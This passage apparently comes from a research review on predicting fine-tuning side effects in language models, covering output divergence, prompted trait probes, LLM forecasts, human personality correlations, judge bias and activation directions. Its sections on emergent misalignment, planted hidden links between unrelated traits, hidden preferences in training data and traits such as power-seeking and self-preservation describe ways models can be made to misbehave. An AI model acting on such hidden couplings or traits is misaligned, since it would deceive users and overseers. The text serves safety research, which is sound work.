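Distance from neutral may still indicate how much will change in total. *TMS* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, proves a limit on such change. If a score runs from 0 to 1, fine-tuning can change its average by no more than the average of √(2 × KL), where KL is the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original. For the 0.10 in the example, the limit is 0.46. The probability of "invest" rises by only 0.2 under risk-taking and falls by only 0.2 under caution, so the limit is loose and is the same in both directions. It also holds only for the prompts on which the divergence was calculated, so a small divergence on cooking questions does not limit how much replies to questions about revenge can change.

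Direction matters less when the side effect can go only one way. Forgetting is such a case, since fine-tuning on a new task usually makes a model worse at old ones. According to *RL's Razor* (2025), the KL divergence from the original model on the new task predicts how much worse the model gets. Its clearest demonstration uses a small image classifier that first learned to recognize odd and even digits and to recognize clothes. Further training on the digits made it worse at recognizing clothes, and the drop in performance followed the same curve against the divergence on the digits for both supervised and reinforcement learning.

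The pattern is less clear in language models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which learned new facts by several methods. With one set of facts, larger divergences came with more forgetting of mathematics and instruction following. With a set of biomedical questions, this correlation was often negative. Each correlation rests on only six points, so the evidence against the pattern is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that the pattern holds.

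These results are also hard to use for forecasts, because both studies measured the divergence of a model that had already finished training. To make a forecast, a researcher would have to use the divergence that a trait prompt causes instead, and assume that training will change the model by a similar amount and in a similar way.

### Cheaper maps of whole models

Estimating a divergence for every pair of conditions is slow if each pair needs its own set of replies. Two groups have found faster methods for comparing whole models, which could also be used to compare one model under different trait prompts.

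Oyama and colleagues avoid generating text at all, because their map uses log-probabilities for a fixed collection of *N* replies. After subtracting the average of each model's list from every entry, they have a list ξ for each model, and

KL(*i*, *j*) ≈ (1/2*N*) × (squared distance between ξᵢ and ξⱼ)

The approximation works because the KL divergence between two close distributions is about half the variance of their log ratio. In the savings example, with the neutral probabilities as weights, it gives 0.12 for the divergence between risk-taking and neutral (the true value is 0.10) and 0.48 for the divergence between risk-taking and caution (the true value is 0.44). Oyama and colleagues checked it on real models against estimates from generated replies. The two methods ranked the pairs of models very similarly for eight models and 10,000 prompts (ρ = 0.94) and somewhat less similarly for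 24 models and 1,000 prompts (ρ = 0.83).

This saves a lot of computation because each new condition needs only one pass over the collection, however many others it is compared with. With 24 traits, comparing all 276 pairs takes 25 passes, including the neutral one. Subtracting the neutral list from the list for trait A also gives the output shift directly, so the method preserves its direction. The method's weakness is that the replies are fixed, so if none of them contains malicious advice, the lists can't show that a prompt has made such advice more probable. The approximation may also fail for a prompt that changes the model's behavior drastically.

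One of their experiments came close to forecasting behavior. They fitted a statistical model that predicts scores on five standard tests from the lists, then used it to predict how each score would change when they edited the prompt, for example by repeating it. On models not used in the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.25 to 0.73, depending on the test and the edit. Shifts in log-probability can therefore partly predict changes in performance, at least for these simple edits.

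*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) measures the distance between models using only the text of their replies, so it could include closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers gave 32 models the same 10,000 prompts and used an encoder to convert each reply into a list of 4,096 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two models is the average distance between their replies to the same prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini were the closest pair, at 6.8, while GPT-2, from 2019, was 88.5 from the others on average. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbor was from the same family.

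The ranking of distances hardly depended on the encoder. When Qiao and colleagues tried three other encoders, one of them 73 times smaller, the new distances correlated with the originals at 0.92 to 0.93. But they collected only one reply per model and prompt. If a model that samples its replies answered every prompt twice, the two sets of replies would be some distance apart, so part of every measured distance is due to chance. This matters little when comparing GPT-2 with GPT-5.2, but it could matter a great deal when comparing two trait prompts in one model, where the real differences may be much smaller.

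The two papers show that output divergence takes little compute to measure and is reasonably stable, as any useful predictor must be, but neither tested whether traits with similar outputs change together in training.

### Prompting for one trait and scoring another

The most direct evidence comes from Hunter and colleagues. They prompted a model to show trait A, scored its replies to the test questions for trait B, and used the change in B's score to predict how training on A would change B. This method compares outputs on shared prompts using the LLM judge's scores instead of a divergence between probabilities. Unlike a distance, the prediction can be negative, and it can differ between A's effect on B and B's effect on A.

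| What the model was given | Model | Training to forecast | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt asking for the trait | Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron | SFT | 0.58 |
| System prompt asking for the trait | Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron | GRPO | 0.52 |
| Eight examples of the trait | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | SFT | 0.67 |
| Eight examples of the trait | Qwen3.5-9B | SFT | 0.16 |

The system-prompt forecast is useful because it reaches a correlation of 0.58 without training and requires only the ability to prompt a model and score its replies. The side effects of SFT and GRPO correlate with each other at only 0.42, so a system prompt predicted each method's side effects better than the other method did.

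There are reasons to be cautious about this figure. Shared drift, which ignores trait A, also reaches 0.58, though over three models instead of two. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so it presumably misses whatever part of the drift comes from fine-tuning, and a forecast that combined prompted side effects with shared drift might beat either alone. Prompted side effects were also more similar across models than SFT side effects, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.71. Perhaps a system prompt mostly brings out what any model has learned about the words in it, such as that spiteful characters tend to be vengeful. Prompted side effects would then be less informative about how a particular model's weights link two traits.

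Prompting also failed for one of the traits that matter most for safety, compliance with harmful requests. No system prompt that Hunter and colleagues used noticeably increased it in either chat model, whereas SFT on 50 examples did so in all three models. Prompting therefore can't be used to forecast the side effects of training for harmful compliance. A developer's safety training may block the effect of a prompt but not the effect of fine-tuning.

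The gap between the two results for examples is harder to explain. Prompting with eight examples failed to bring out the trait in 6 of 24 cases in the chat model and in 2 of 24 in its base model. Hunter and colleagues excluded these failures, so they can't explain the gap by themselves, but the chat model's remaining runs may have been weak too. A base model has no settled style and tends to continue whatever pattern precedes it, while a chat model has been trained extensively to answer as itself. The eight examples also came from the set used for SFT. Some of the 0.67 may reflect the shared wording and tone of those examples, which the chat model may have picked up only when it was trained on them.

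### Finding a link that ordinary replies don't show

Prompting could predict joint change well across hundreds of pairs and still miss a particular link that nobody suspects. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Couplings* by planting links. They wrote 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated traits, mixed them with ordinary web text and trained models on the mixture. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. Another loves owls and acacia trees, and a third studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity.

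After this training, the models seemed normal, and none of them discouraged friendship when asked about it. Hahm and colleagues then fine-tuned them on only one habit, such as the rubber-duck style, with examples that never mentioned the other. The second habit appeared in 23% to 93% of replies to questions about it, depending on the character and the model. The same fine-tuning never produced it in models that hadn't seen the documents.

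System prompts exposed the link without the fine-tuning. Hahm and colleagues wrote three prompts for each character that asked for the first habit without mentioning the second. The second habit then appeared in 56% of replies for the owl lover, 47% for the would-be conqueror and 45% for Ducky. With the same prompts, it appeared in 0% of replies from a model that had not been trained on the documents. Comparing the two models' ordinary replies would not have revealed the link, and neither would a list of the traits, since rubber ducks have no obvious connection with ending friendships.

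So prompting for trait A can reveal what training for A would bring out, even when the model's default behavior doesn't show it. Hahm and colleagues had an advantage in this test because they knew which second habit to ask about. The owl model preferred acacias in only 9% of replies when it was fine-tuned to love eagles instead of owls, and in 0% when it was fine-tuned to love cats. With links this specific, a tester might have to try many prompts before finding one that reveals a link, and deliberately hidden triggers make the search harder.

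Two traits can also be linked through a third. When Hahm and colleagues added documents about a different character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style made the model recommend whisky in 64% of replies, although no document mentioned both rubber ducks and whisky. Someone who prompted for the rubber-duck style and then asked only about friendship would have missed the whisky recommendations.

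### Which questions to ask

The results of all these methods depend on the choice of probe prompts. Qiao and colleagues took theirs from 13 public tests, which consist largely of exam questions, mathematics and programming. A spiteful model and a kind one may solve an equation the same way, so the two traits would look alike on such prompts. Hunter and colleagues' questions each target a particular trait, which makes its effects visible but requires someone to think of the trait beforehand. A broad set of questions can reveal unexpected differences, but most of the questions will be unrelated to any given trait and will dilute the measured difference.

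A small, well-chosen set of prompts might be enough. Qiao and colleagues found that a single pattern accounted for 63% of the variation between prompts in how models disagreed, and five patterns for 77%. They suggest that a few informative prompts could replace many of the 10,000, but they didn't try to select them. Their patterns also describe differences between companies' models, and the prompts that best distinguish GPT from Llama may not distinguish caution from deference.

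### When style drowns out the trait

Much of the difference between two sets of replies is in their style. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) took replies from a chat model and checked, at each position, how highly the base model ranked the token the chat model chose. According to the summary in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), the two models agreed at most positions and differed mainly on stylistic tokens such as connecting phrases. For models trained to reason at length, the 2025 paper found the largest differences on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". It also notes that the gap between chat and base models shrinks as a reply goes on, because the earlier text already constrains what comes next. A divergence summed over all positions will therefore give a lot of weight to how replies begin.

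This can reverse a comparison. Suppose the savings example has a second question with one stock reply full of exclamation marks, and the prompts for risk-taking and for caution both raise that reply's log-probability by 2. Both output shifts gain the same entry, which has nothing to do with risk. Their cosine rises from −0.87 to +0.74, so opposite traits look similar. Subtracting the average shift over many traits, as Zhao and Zhong did, would remove the effect of the exclamation marks if every trait prompt produced them, but not if only these two did.

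Fine-tuning teaches style too, though, so a measure that removed all traces of style would miss any spillover that comes from it. *The Imitation Game* (2026) compared SFT and GRPO on reasoning problems and found that SFT changed the probabilities of more tokens, including many related to formatting and description. GRPO mostly changed the probabilities of words that matter for mathematics and procedure. But a system prompt asking for cooperation may produce a different style from the training examples, and a forecast based on the prompted replies would then include the wrong style.

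To find out what a divergence consists of, we can measure how much of it a given trait explains. A trait score is calculated from the reply, so two sets of scores can't be further apart, in KL or JS divergence, than the two sets of replies they came from. Dividing the divergence between the scores by the divergence between the replies gives the share of the change that the trait captures. In the savings example, a judge who records only whether a reply advises holding off would see that advice drop from 40% to 20% under risk-taking, a divergence of 0.09 nats, or 87% of the total. A judge who records only whether a reply refers the user to an expert would see no change, so that trait would capture 0%.

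Arnold and Lörch (2025) applied this idea to emergent misalignment in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*. They described traits in plain English, had an LLM judge score replies for each, and calculated what percentage of the total change in a model's outputs during fine-tuning each trait captured. The traits included alignment and verbosity, so the method can distinguish a model that has become malicious from one that has only become terse. The percentages don't have to add up to 100, because a single change in the replies can affect several scores. They analyzed training that had already happened, but the same calculation would work on prompted replies. It could show, before any training, whether two traits shift outputs similarly because both make the model bolder or only because both make its replies shorter.

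## Can a language model judge which traits will change together?

Measuring output divergence requires running the model under study. Asking another language model takes less work, because it can work from a description of the traits alone. Suppose a developer wants to know whether training for cooperation will also raise compliance with harmful requests. They could ask an LLM judge how similar the two descriptions are, or show it replies from a cooperative model and a compliant one and ask how similar those are. They could also ask it directly how training for cooperation will affect compliance.

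Only the last of these requires a forecast. The model can predict that A will raise or lower B, and it can give a different answer for the effect of B on A. A similarity rating, like any symmetric distance, is the same in both directions and doesn't show whether a trait will rise or fall.

### Similar meanings

Published tests of a judge's similarity ratings against the results of training are hard to find. The closest is a test of a sentence encoder, the kind of tool that Qiao and colleagues used to compare replies by meaning. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They trained four open models on 49 of the values, one value at a time, and scored how far each run moved the model toward all the others. Some runs used SFT and others direct preference optimization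 (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favor the better one. The encoder's similarity score for the written descriptions of two values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with how far training on one moved the model toward the other.

Two of the descriptions suggest why. One value is raising concerns and asking necessary clarifying questions before starting a task, and another is getting on with clear requests without asking unnecessary ones. The wording overlaps, but training on one could easily weaken the other. An encoder may capture the shared topic but not the opposition. A capable LLM judge would probably detect the opposition, so 0.05 is not a fair estimate of how well a judge's ratings would do.

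The same encoder predicted side effects far better from a model's replies than from descriptions of the values. For each value, Liu and colleagues had the model answer a set of prompts in ways that supported the value and in ways that opposed it. They encoded both sets of replies and averaged the differences to get a direction for each value. Similarity between these directions predicted side effects less well than the best measure from inside the models, which reached 0.45.

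A comparison by Liu and colleagues also indirectly tests how well a language model groups values. It includes LitmusValues, an existing scheme that uses a language model to sort values into 16 categories drawn from theories of human values. If the categories are a good guide, training on two values from the same category should have similar side effects. Liu and colleagues measured how many standard deviations better each scheme grouped the side effects than random groups of the same sizes. LitmusValues scored 1.62, compared with 0.95 for a scheme based on encoded descriptions and 2.61 for their own scheme, which is based on the models' internal states. The language model's categories contained some information about side effects, but categories are coarse, and ratings of individual pairs could do better or worse.

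Meaning seems to be a better guide when the traits are simple preferences. Zhao and Zhong grouped colors by hue, animals by kind and cities by region. In all 30 of their experimental conditions, a teacher's favorite affected answers from its own group more than answers from other groups. A judge could have used these groups to predict the changes if it knew the teacher's trait, but not if it saw only the training data, such as lists of numbers. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), forecasts based on keywords and on meaning put the rate of a hidden behavior at 0%, but training raised it to 63.4%.

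### Ten forecasts from Claude

Hunter and colleagues described their experiment to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to predict how SFT for each trait would affect every other trait. Claude could read the definitions, test questions, system prompts and scoring rubrics, but not the results. It also predicted the effects of training that pushed a trait down, which the group had tried for seven traits.

They repeated this with ten sets of instructions, eight of which gave Claude a theory to apply. One theory was that SFT mostly teaches surface style, so a trait will seem to change wherever the judge scores that style higher. Another was that a model infers a character from the examples and then plays that character everywhere. Others were that traits are directions in the model's internal state, or that traits go together as they do in people. In the other two sets, they gave Claude no theory, and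 in one of those they told it to go with what felt right.

The forecasts' correlations with measured spillover ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35. The two forecasts made without a theory were among the best, at 0.34 to 0.35. Another of the best came from telling Claude to expect broad, unspecific effects, like those of training on another model's seemingly unrelated output. But repeated runs of one theory-free version ranged from 0.29 to 0.35, and the confidence intervals of the leading forecasts overlapped, so no theory was clearly ahead. The theories seem to have added little to what Claude would have guessed without them.

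All ten did worse than prompting the model for trait A or using the shared drift, which both scored 0.58. Having to make one forecast for all three models explains little of Claude's shortfall. The three models' results correlate with each other at 0.69 on average, so a single forecast equal to their average would correlate with each model's results at √((1 + 2 × 0.69)/3), or about 0.89.

Claude may have missed the shared drift or misjudged the links between particular traits. If most of the error comes from missing the drift, a researcher could measure the drift in a few runs and add it to Claude's forecast.

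A judge that reads only trait descriptions also cannot account for differences between models, and no theory can fix this. Hahm and colleagues planted a link between two unrelated habits in a model. The judge would give the same answer for that model as for one without the link.

### Asking a model about itself

The model about to be fine-tuned might do better if it has some access to its own tendencies. Hunter and colleagues asked each of their three models whether training it on trait A would raise its trait B, lower it or leave it unchanged. They asked directly, asked again after having the model reflect on how fine-tuning selects a persona, and asked a third time with five training examples in place of each trait's name and definition. They averaged the answers for each pair of traits.

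The averages correlated with the actual changes at 0.23 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.25 for its base model and 0.24 for Nemotron. The models got the direction right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for one of Claude's best forecasts. These results don't look much like self-knowledge, because the base model did as well as the other two despite having no settled character, and Claude did slightly better without any access to the three models. But Claude is also far more capable, so the smaller models may still have some information about themselves that Claude lacks, and use it badly.

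A model can learn to predict its own behavior, but the training also changes that behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models fine-tuned on records of what they had done became far better at predicting their behavior. Gemma's behavior hardly changed during fine-tuning, so its predictions stayed close to what it actually did. Llama's behavior changed the most, and its predictions partly described how it had behaved before fine-tuning.

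### Training a forecaster

Another group of researchers trained a model as a forecaster to predict the results of fine-tuning. They took 100 fields of advice, such as careers and finance, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on slightly harmful advice in each one. The researchers gave the forecaster a few examples from one field and a question from another, and trained it to produce the answer that the fine-tuned copy had given. They used 2,500 training pairs from half of the fields and kept the other half for testing. An LLM judge scored the predicted and actual answers for harm, from 0 to 100.

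The results depended on model size. With 4 billion parameters, the forecaster came closer to the actual scores than any of the simpler methods, including showing the same examples to an untrained model. With 0.5 billion, it was less accurate than a forecast that ignored which field the copy had trained on. That forecast was almost perfect because the choice of field hardly affected such a small model's behavior. Nearly all of the change was drift, so the forecaster had little to add.

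The researchers point out that the test was easy, because anyone who has seen a few examples of harmful advice spreading from one field to another can guess the rest. They tried again with everyday habits and preferences. A 14-billion-parameter model also did well there, but those links were still fairly easy to guess. For example, a model trained to say that it dreams of being an artist also tended to say that it handles stress with creative activities. They then looked for side effects that would surprise a person, including nine cases from earlier research, but couldn't reproduce them in models of up to 14 billion parameters. They suspect the models were too small. So it remains unknown whether a trained forecaster would have predicted emergent misalignment before anyone had seen it, which is the sort of case that matters most. The method also needs dozens of fine-tuned copies before it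 can make its first forecast.

### Correlations borrowed from people

Many human traits are correlated. Narcissists tend to seek power, and modest people tend not to be narcissists. Language models learn from human writing and may have picked up the same correlations, so one of Claude's ten forecasts relied on human psychology.

For this forecast, Hunter and colleagues matched their traits to the nearest ones in established systems, such as the Big Five and HEXACO, a six-trait system that includes honesty-humility. They listed 27 pairs of traits with evidence from research on people and grouped them into three tiers by strength. Honesty-humility and narcissism are in the top tier, with a correlation of about −0.40 in a meta-analysis.

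That left most of the matrix empty, and Claude filled it in. It gave each trait a score on six broad factors, including dark traits, rule-following and empathy. If ℓ is a trait's list of six scores, the forecast is

*S*(A → B) = 0.8 × cos(ℓ_A, ℓ_B) × *r*_A × *r*_B

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The weight *r* is below 1 for traits without a close human counterpart, such as claiming to be sentient. With a cosine of −0.75 and both weights at 1, the forecast is −0.60. The whole matrix depends on scores that Claude chose after reading the evidence, and very few of its cells come from a measured human correlation.

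The forecast had a correlation of 0.32 with the measured spillover, rising to 0.41 for the pairs in the top tier. Some of its individual predictions were badly wrong:

| Trained trait → affected trait | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility → narcissism | −0.60 | −0.59 |
| Narcissism → honesty-humility | −0.60 | −0.08 |
| Power-seeking → honesty-humility | −0.74 | −0.04 |
| Narcissism → spitefulness | +0.3 to +0.6 | −0.05 |
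| Acquiring resources → spitefulness | +0.3 to +0.6 | −0.17 |
| Cooperation → agreeableness | a rise | −0.52 |
| Cooperation → care for the user | a rise | −0.52 |
| Certainty → agreeableness | about 0 | −2.2 |

Because the formula is symmetric, it was almost exactly right about the effect of honesty-humility on narcissism and wrong about the reverse.

Spitefulness has the same problem on a larger scale. Psychologists often treat the dark traits as sharing a common core, which implies that training for one should raise the others. Training for spite did raise several of them, and the forecast of its effects was good (ρ = 0.63). But training for the other dark traits barely changed spite, and the forecast of effects on spite correlated with the results at only −0.26.

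The forecast was that cooperation training would make the model kinder, but it made the model harsher. Across all the effects of this training, the forecast correlated negatively with the actual changes (−0.44).

Nothing in the human evidence suggested that certainty would have a large effect on agreeableness. Perhaps a model that learns to state opinions flatly also sounds less accommodating. If so, the effect comes from how replies sound, and a theory of personality would not predict it.

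The forecast also failed for traits that people don't have in the same form. It predicted changes in narcissism, power-seeking, harmful compliance and claims of superintelligence fairly well, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.71, but the correlation for self-preservation was −0.14.

A more general reason to expect such failures is that human correlations compare different people at one time, whereas spillover happens within one model when someone fine-tunes it. Temperament or upbringing may make some people both cooperative and agreeable, in which case teaching someone to cooperate wouldn't make them agreeable.

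### Do the traits go together, or only the words?

These correlations may be inaccurate even for people. Most come from ratings, and someone who rates a colleague as friendly may also rate them as warm because the words have similar meanings, without remembering anything warm the colleague did.

The anthropologists Shweder and D'Andrade made this argument in a series of papers from the 1960s to 1980. *Personality Traits* (Romer and Revelle, 1984) summarizes their evidence, which came from seven studies. Observers in these studies recorded people's behavior as it happened and later rated the same people from memory. Observers also judged how similar the behavior categories were in meaning. The correlations between traits in the remembered ratings closely matched the similarities in meaning (0.75 on average). The correlations in the recorded behavior were a poor match for both the similarities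 in meaning (0.26) and the remembered ratings (about 0.25). Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that raters who can't recall everything fill the gaps with things that seem similar in meaning, which they called systematic distortion.

Critics replied that the records of behavior were at fault, not the ratings. Block, Weiss and Thorne objected in 1979 that many other factors, such as how the researchers defined each behavior, could cause the mismatch. Romer and Revelle pointed out that observers usually recorded only the category that fitted best. If somebody offers advice, the observer marks "advise" and leaves "suggest" blank, so two near-synonyms look unrelated. In one of Shweder and D'Andrade's own studies, those two categories had a correlation of 0.00 in the immediate record and 0.51 in the remembered ratings. Observers in that study were free to mark several categories, but they may not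 have done so.

To test this explanation, Romer and Revelle gave eight graduate students 32 one-line descriptions of eight invented men. One described Rick as self-confident at the meeting. Four students chose which of eight traits best fit each description, and the other four rated each description on all eight traits. All eight students then rated the men from memory.

| How students recorded the descriptions | Match with meaning, at once | Match with meaning, from memory |
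|---|---|---|
| Picked one trait | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Rated all eight traits | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The students who picked one trait reproduced the pattern that Shweder and D'Andrade had found, but those who rated all eight did not. The experiment is very small, and its descriptions already consisted of trait words, so the immediate ratings were bound to reflect meaning to some extent. It shows that the recording method can create the gap, but not that the method created the whole gap in the earlier studies.

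In *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, Semin and Greenslade offered a compromise in which the distortion depends on the kind of word. They argued that similarity of meaning affects ratings that use trait adjectives but not ratings that use verbs for particular acts, which describe what a person did in a situation.

According to *semanticfa* (2026), Arnulf and colleagues found in 2014 that computer-measured similarity in the wording of workplace survey questions explained 47% to 79% of the variance in how answers to them correlated. In 2025, Hommel and Arslan tested an encoder they had trained to predict such correlations from the text of the questions. After they adjusted for sampling error, its predictions correlated with the real values at 0.59 for single questions and 0.84 for whole questionnaire scales.

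Romer and Revelle would expect these results from any good questionnaire, since questions about the same trait should resemble each other and get similar answers. But *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) warns that people may answer similar sentences alike even when the underlying traits have little in common. Questions that a language model rates as dissimilar can also have strongly correlated answers in surveys about software and other products, according to *Identifying Semantic Similarity for UX Items from Established Questionnaires Using ChatGPT-4* (2024).

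Some of the 0.32 for the forecast from human psychology may therefore come from the meanings of the trait names. That forecast did no better than the ones Claude made without any theory, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

### When one judge both rates and scores

The distortion that Shweder and D'Andrade described becomes a practical problem if the same LLM judge rates the similarity of two traits and then scores the replies for both. If the judge treats spite and punitiveness as nearly the same thing, it will rate them as similar, and it may also give a spiteful reply a high score for punitiveness even when the reply recommends no punishment. The similarity rating would then seem to predict spillover only because the same error affected both the rating and the scores.

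Suppose, as an extreme case with invented numbers, that training raises trait A by 1 and changes nothing else, but the judge inflates every other trait's score by 0.3 times that trait's similarity to A. Traits with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 then appear to rise by 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09. The rank correlation between similarity and measured spillover is 1, though no spillover occurred. These numbers would not look odd, since the typical side effect in Hunter and colleagues' runs was about a quarter of the intended effect.

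*COMPASS 2.0* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the problem for methods that score people's speech against a questionnaire. Let *a*ᵢ be the encoding of question *i* and *x* the encoding of what a person said, and let the score be their product, *a*ᵢ · *x*. If speech varies at random, equally in every direction, with variance σ², then

Cov(*a*ᵢ · *x*, *a*ⱼ · *x*) = σ² (*a*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ)

The scores for two questions correlate exactly as much as their wordings resemble each other. Random text would produce plausible correlations between symptoms or traits, even though it contains no information about anyone.

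A similar effect occurs with an LLM judge, although it reads a reply in a more complicated way. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 2,377 student essays. When a judge gave all of an essay's sub-scores at once, the scores partly reflected one overall impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. Asking for each sub-score separately halved the effect. The study found no convincing evidence that the judges showed a stronger halo effect than trained human graders, so replacing them with people wouldn't remove the problem.

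The same study found that changing the version of the judge model can also create false spillover. Each of five version changes made the grading harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If a provider updates the judge after a researcher scores the original model but before the researcher scores the fine-tuned one, every trait may seem to change.

Hunter and colleagues avoided the simplest form of the shared-judge problem by having Claude make the forecasts and GPT-5.6-luna score the replies. They also scored each trait on its own set of questions. But Claude could read the scoring rubrics. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so they may associate the same traits. The close agreement between two judges doesn't rule this out. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, one model, Qwen-3.6-27B, wrote the SFT examples, labeled the preference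 data, wrote the test scenarios and scored the results. If it misunderstood a value, the mistake could affect every step from the training data to the final score.

The failed forecasts are the best evidence that the scores reflect more than the meanings of words. If GPT-5.6-luna had judged only by those meanings, its scores would have shown cooperation raising agreeableness and narcissism raising spite, but they showed neither. Overlap in meaning could still make a similarity measure look more accurate than it is, because it adds to the measured spillover in the pairs that the measure predicts will move together.

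Semin and Greenslade's distinction suggests asking the judge about acts. Asking whether a reply recommends a punishment leaves less room for association than asking how punitive it is on a scale from 0 to 100. Having the judge name only the trait that best fits each reply would be a worse remedy, because it would repeat the mistake that Romer and Revelle criticized and make related traits look unrelated.

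## Do activation directions predict joint change?

Measurements inside the model might reveal links like those Hahm and colleagues planted, which a judge can't detect from descriptions. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers treat the list as a position in space, and a trait as the direction in which that position moves when the model shows the trait.

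### Extracting a direction

To find a trait's direction, researchers record the activations at one layer while the model shows the trait and while it shows the opposite. They average each set and subtract one average from the other. In this invented example, the model's state has only three numbers:

| Trait | Average state with the trait | Average state with its opposite | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
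| Sycophancy | (4, 1, 3) | (1, 1, −1) | (3, 0, 4) |
| Agreeableness | (2, 3, 3) | (2, 0, −1) | (0, 3, 4) |
| Certainty | (4, 1, −2) | (1, 1, 2) | (3, 0, −4) |

Cosine similarity works here as it does for output shifts. Each direction has a length of 5, so the cosine for sycophancy and agreeableness is (3 × 0 + 0 × 3 + 4 × 4) / (5 × 5), or 0.64. The cosine for sycophancy and certainty is −0.28.

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used this method for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts to elicit it and five to elicit its opposite. They combined each prompt with 30 questions and recorded the model's state at the last token before its reply, which gave 150 states for the trait and 150 for its opposite.

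A direction computed from activations recorded during the replies may reflect the wording of the replies as well as the trait. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided this by having the model read the same reply after two different system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. Since the replies were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

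The directions also depend on the wording of the system prompts. When Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase their prompts, the cosine similarity between the new and original directions averaged 0.88, and the lowest was 0.65. At 0.65, two directions for the same trait are about as far apart as those for sycophancy and agreeableness in the table.

Directions seem to last through training, as they must for a forecast made beforehand to work. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions from early in pretraining still changed the same traits after post-training. *Intrinsic Guardrails* (Aneja, Mittal and colleagues) found that the arrangement of personality directions stayed much the same after harmful fine-tuning.

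### The assumptions behind the cosine

Suppose training for sycophancy moves the model's state a distance *k* along the sycophancy direction. If the cosine between the sycophancy and agreeableness directions is 0.64, the model's position along the agreeableness direction changes by 0.64*k*. This is why the cosine might predict spillover. The argument assumes that training for a trait moves the model only along that trait's direction. It also assumes that a given movement along the agreeableness direction changes agreeable behavior by the same amount, whatever caused the movement.

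Unlike a plain distance, a cosine can be negative, so it can be used to predict that training will lower a trait. But it is symmetric, so its value is the same whichever of the two traits is trained.

### Forecasts from the training data

We don't need to assume where training moves the model if we can tell from the training examples. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Nghiem and colleagues report that Chen's team used these vectors to monitor, predict and reduce the persona changes that fine-tuning causes.

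To make such a forecast, a researcher can run the training replies through the model before fine-tuning, subtract the average state for the model's own replies from the average state for the training replies, and project the difference onto each trait's direction. If the difference in the example above were (1, 0, 1), the projections would be 1.4 for sycophancy, 0.8 for agreeableness and −0.2 for certainty. The projections can detect traits that nobody meant to put into the training replies, which the cosine between two trait directions would miss.

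*From Data to Behavior* takes the idea further and needs no trait directions. The researchers averaged the untrained model's activations at the last token of each training example. They then added this average, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activations while it answered test questions. The training data contained hidden preferences, and these are the rates at which Qwen3-14B named each favorite:

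| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close, but the researchers tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, and someone making a real forecast couldn't choose it that way. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed most of the change. The New York forecast had the wrong direction, possibly because of drift. Training on ordinary data with no hidden preference lowered the New York rate to 0.8%, so the hidden preference may have raised the rate slightly while fine-tuning itself reduced it to almost zero.

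The method also had trouble distinguishing between the effects of training on insecure and secure code, the two kinds used in research on emergent misalignment. Its forecasts of the unsafe reply rate were fairly accurate but almost identical, at 44.9% after training on insecure code and 45.1% after secure code. The actual rates were 45.4% and 47.9%, up from 40.8% before training.

Forecasting took about 450 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3-14B, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for training. That makes it useful as a quick check for hidden preferences, but the New York result shows that a forecast can be badly wrong whether it predicts danger or no danger.

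### Distance between contexts

The persona hierarchy study, with its 120 fine-tuned models, has the clearest successful forecast from internal states, though it compares contexts instead of traits. To measure how far each system prompt moved a model from its default persona, the assistant it plays without special instructions, Zhao and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of web text through the untrained model under each prompt and averaged the activations at the last token. If μ(*s*) is the average under prompt *s* and μ(0) is the average under the default, the distance is

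*d*(*s*) = 1 − cos(μ(*s*), μ(0))

averaged over a band of middle layers. They then fine-tuned the model under *s* and calculated how narrowly the new behavior had stayed with that prompt:

narrowness = rate under *s* − average rate under other prompts

For example, one model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under its training prompt and 39.4% under other prompts, a narrowness of 16.6 points.

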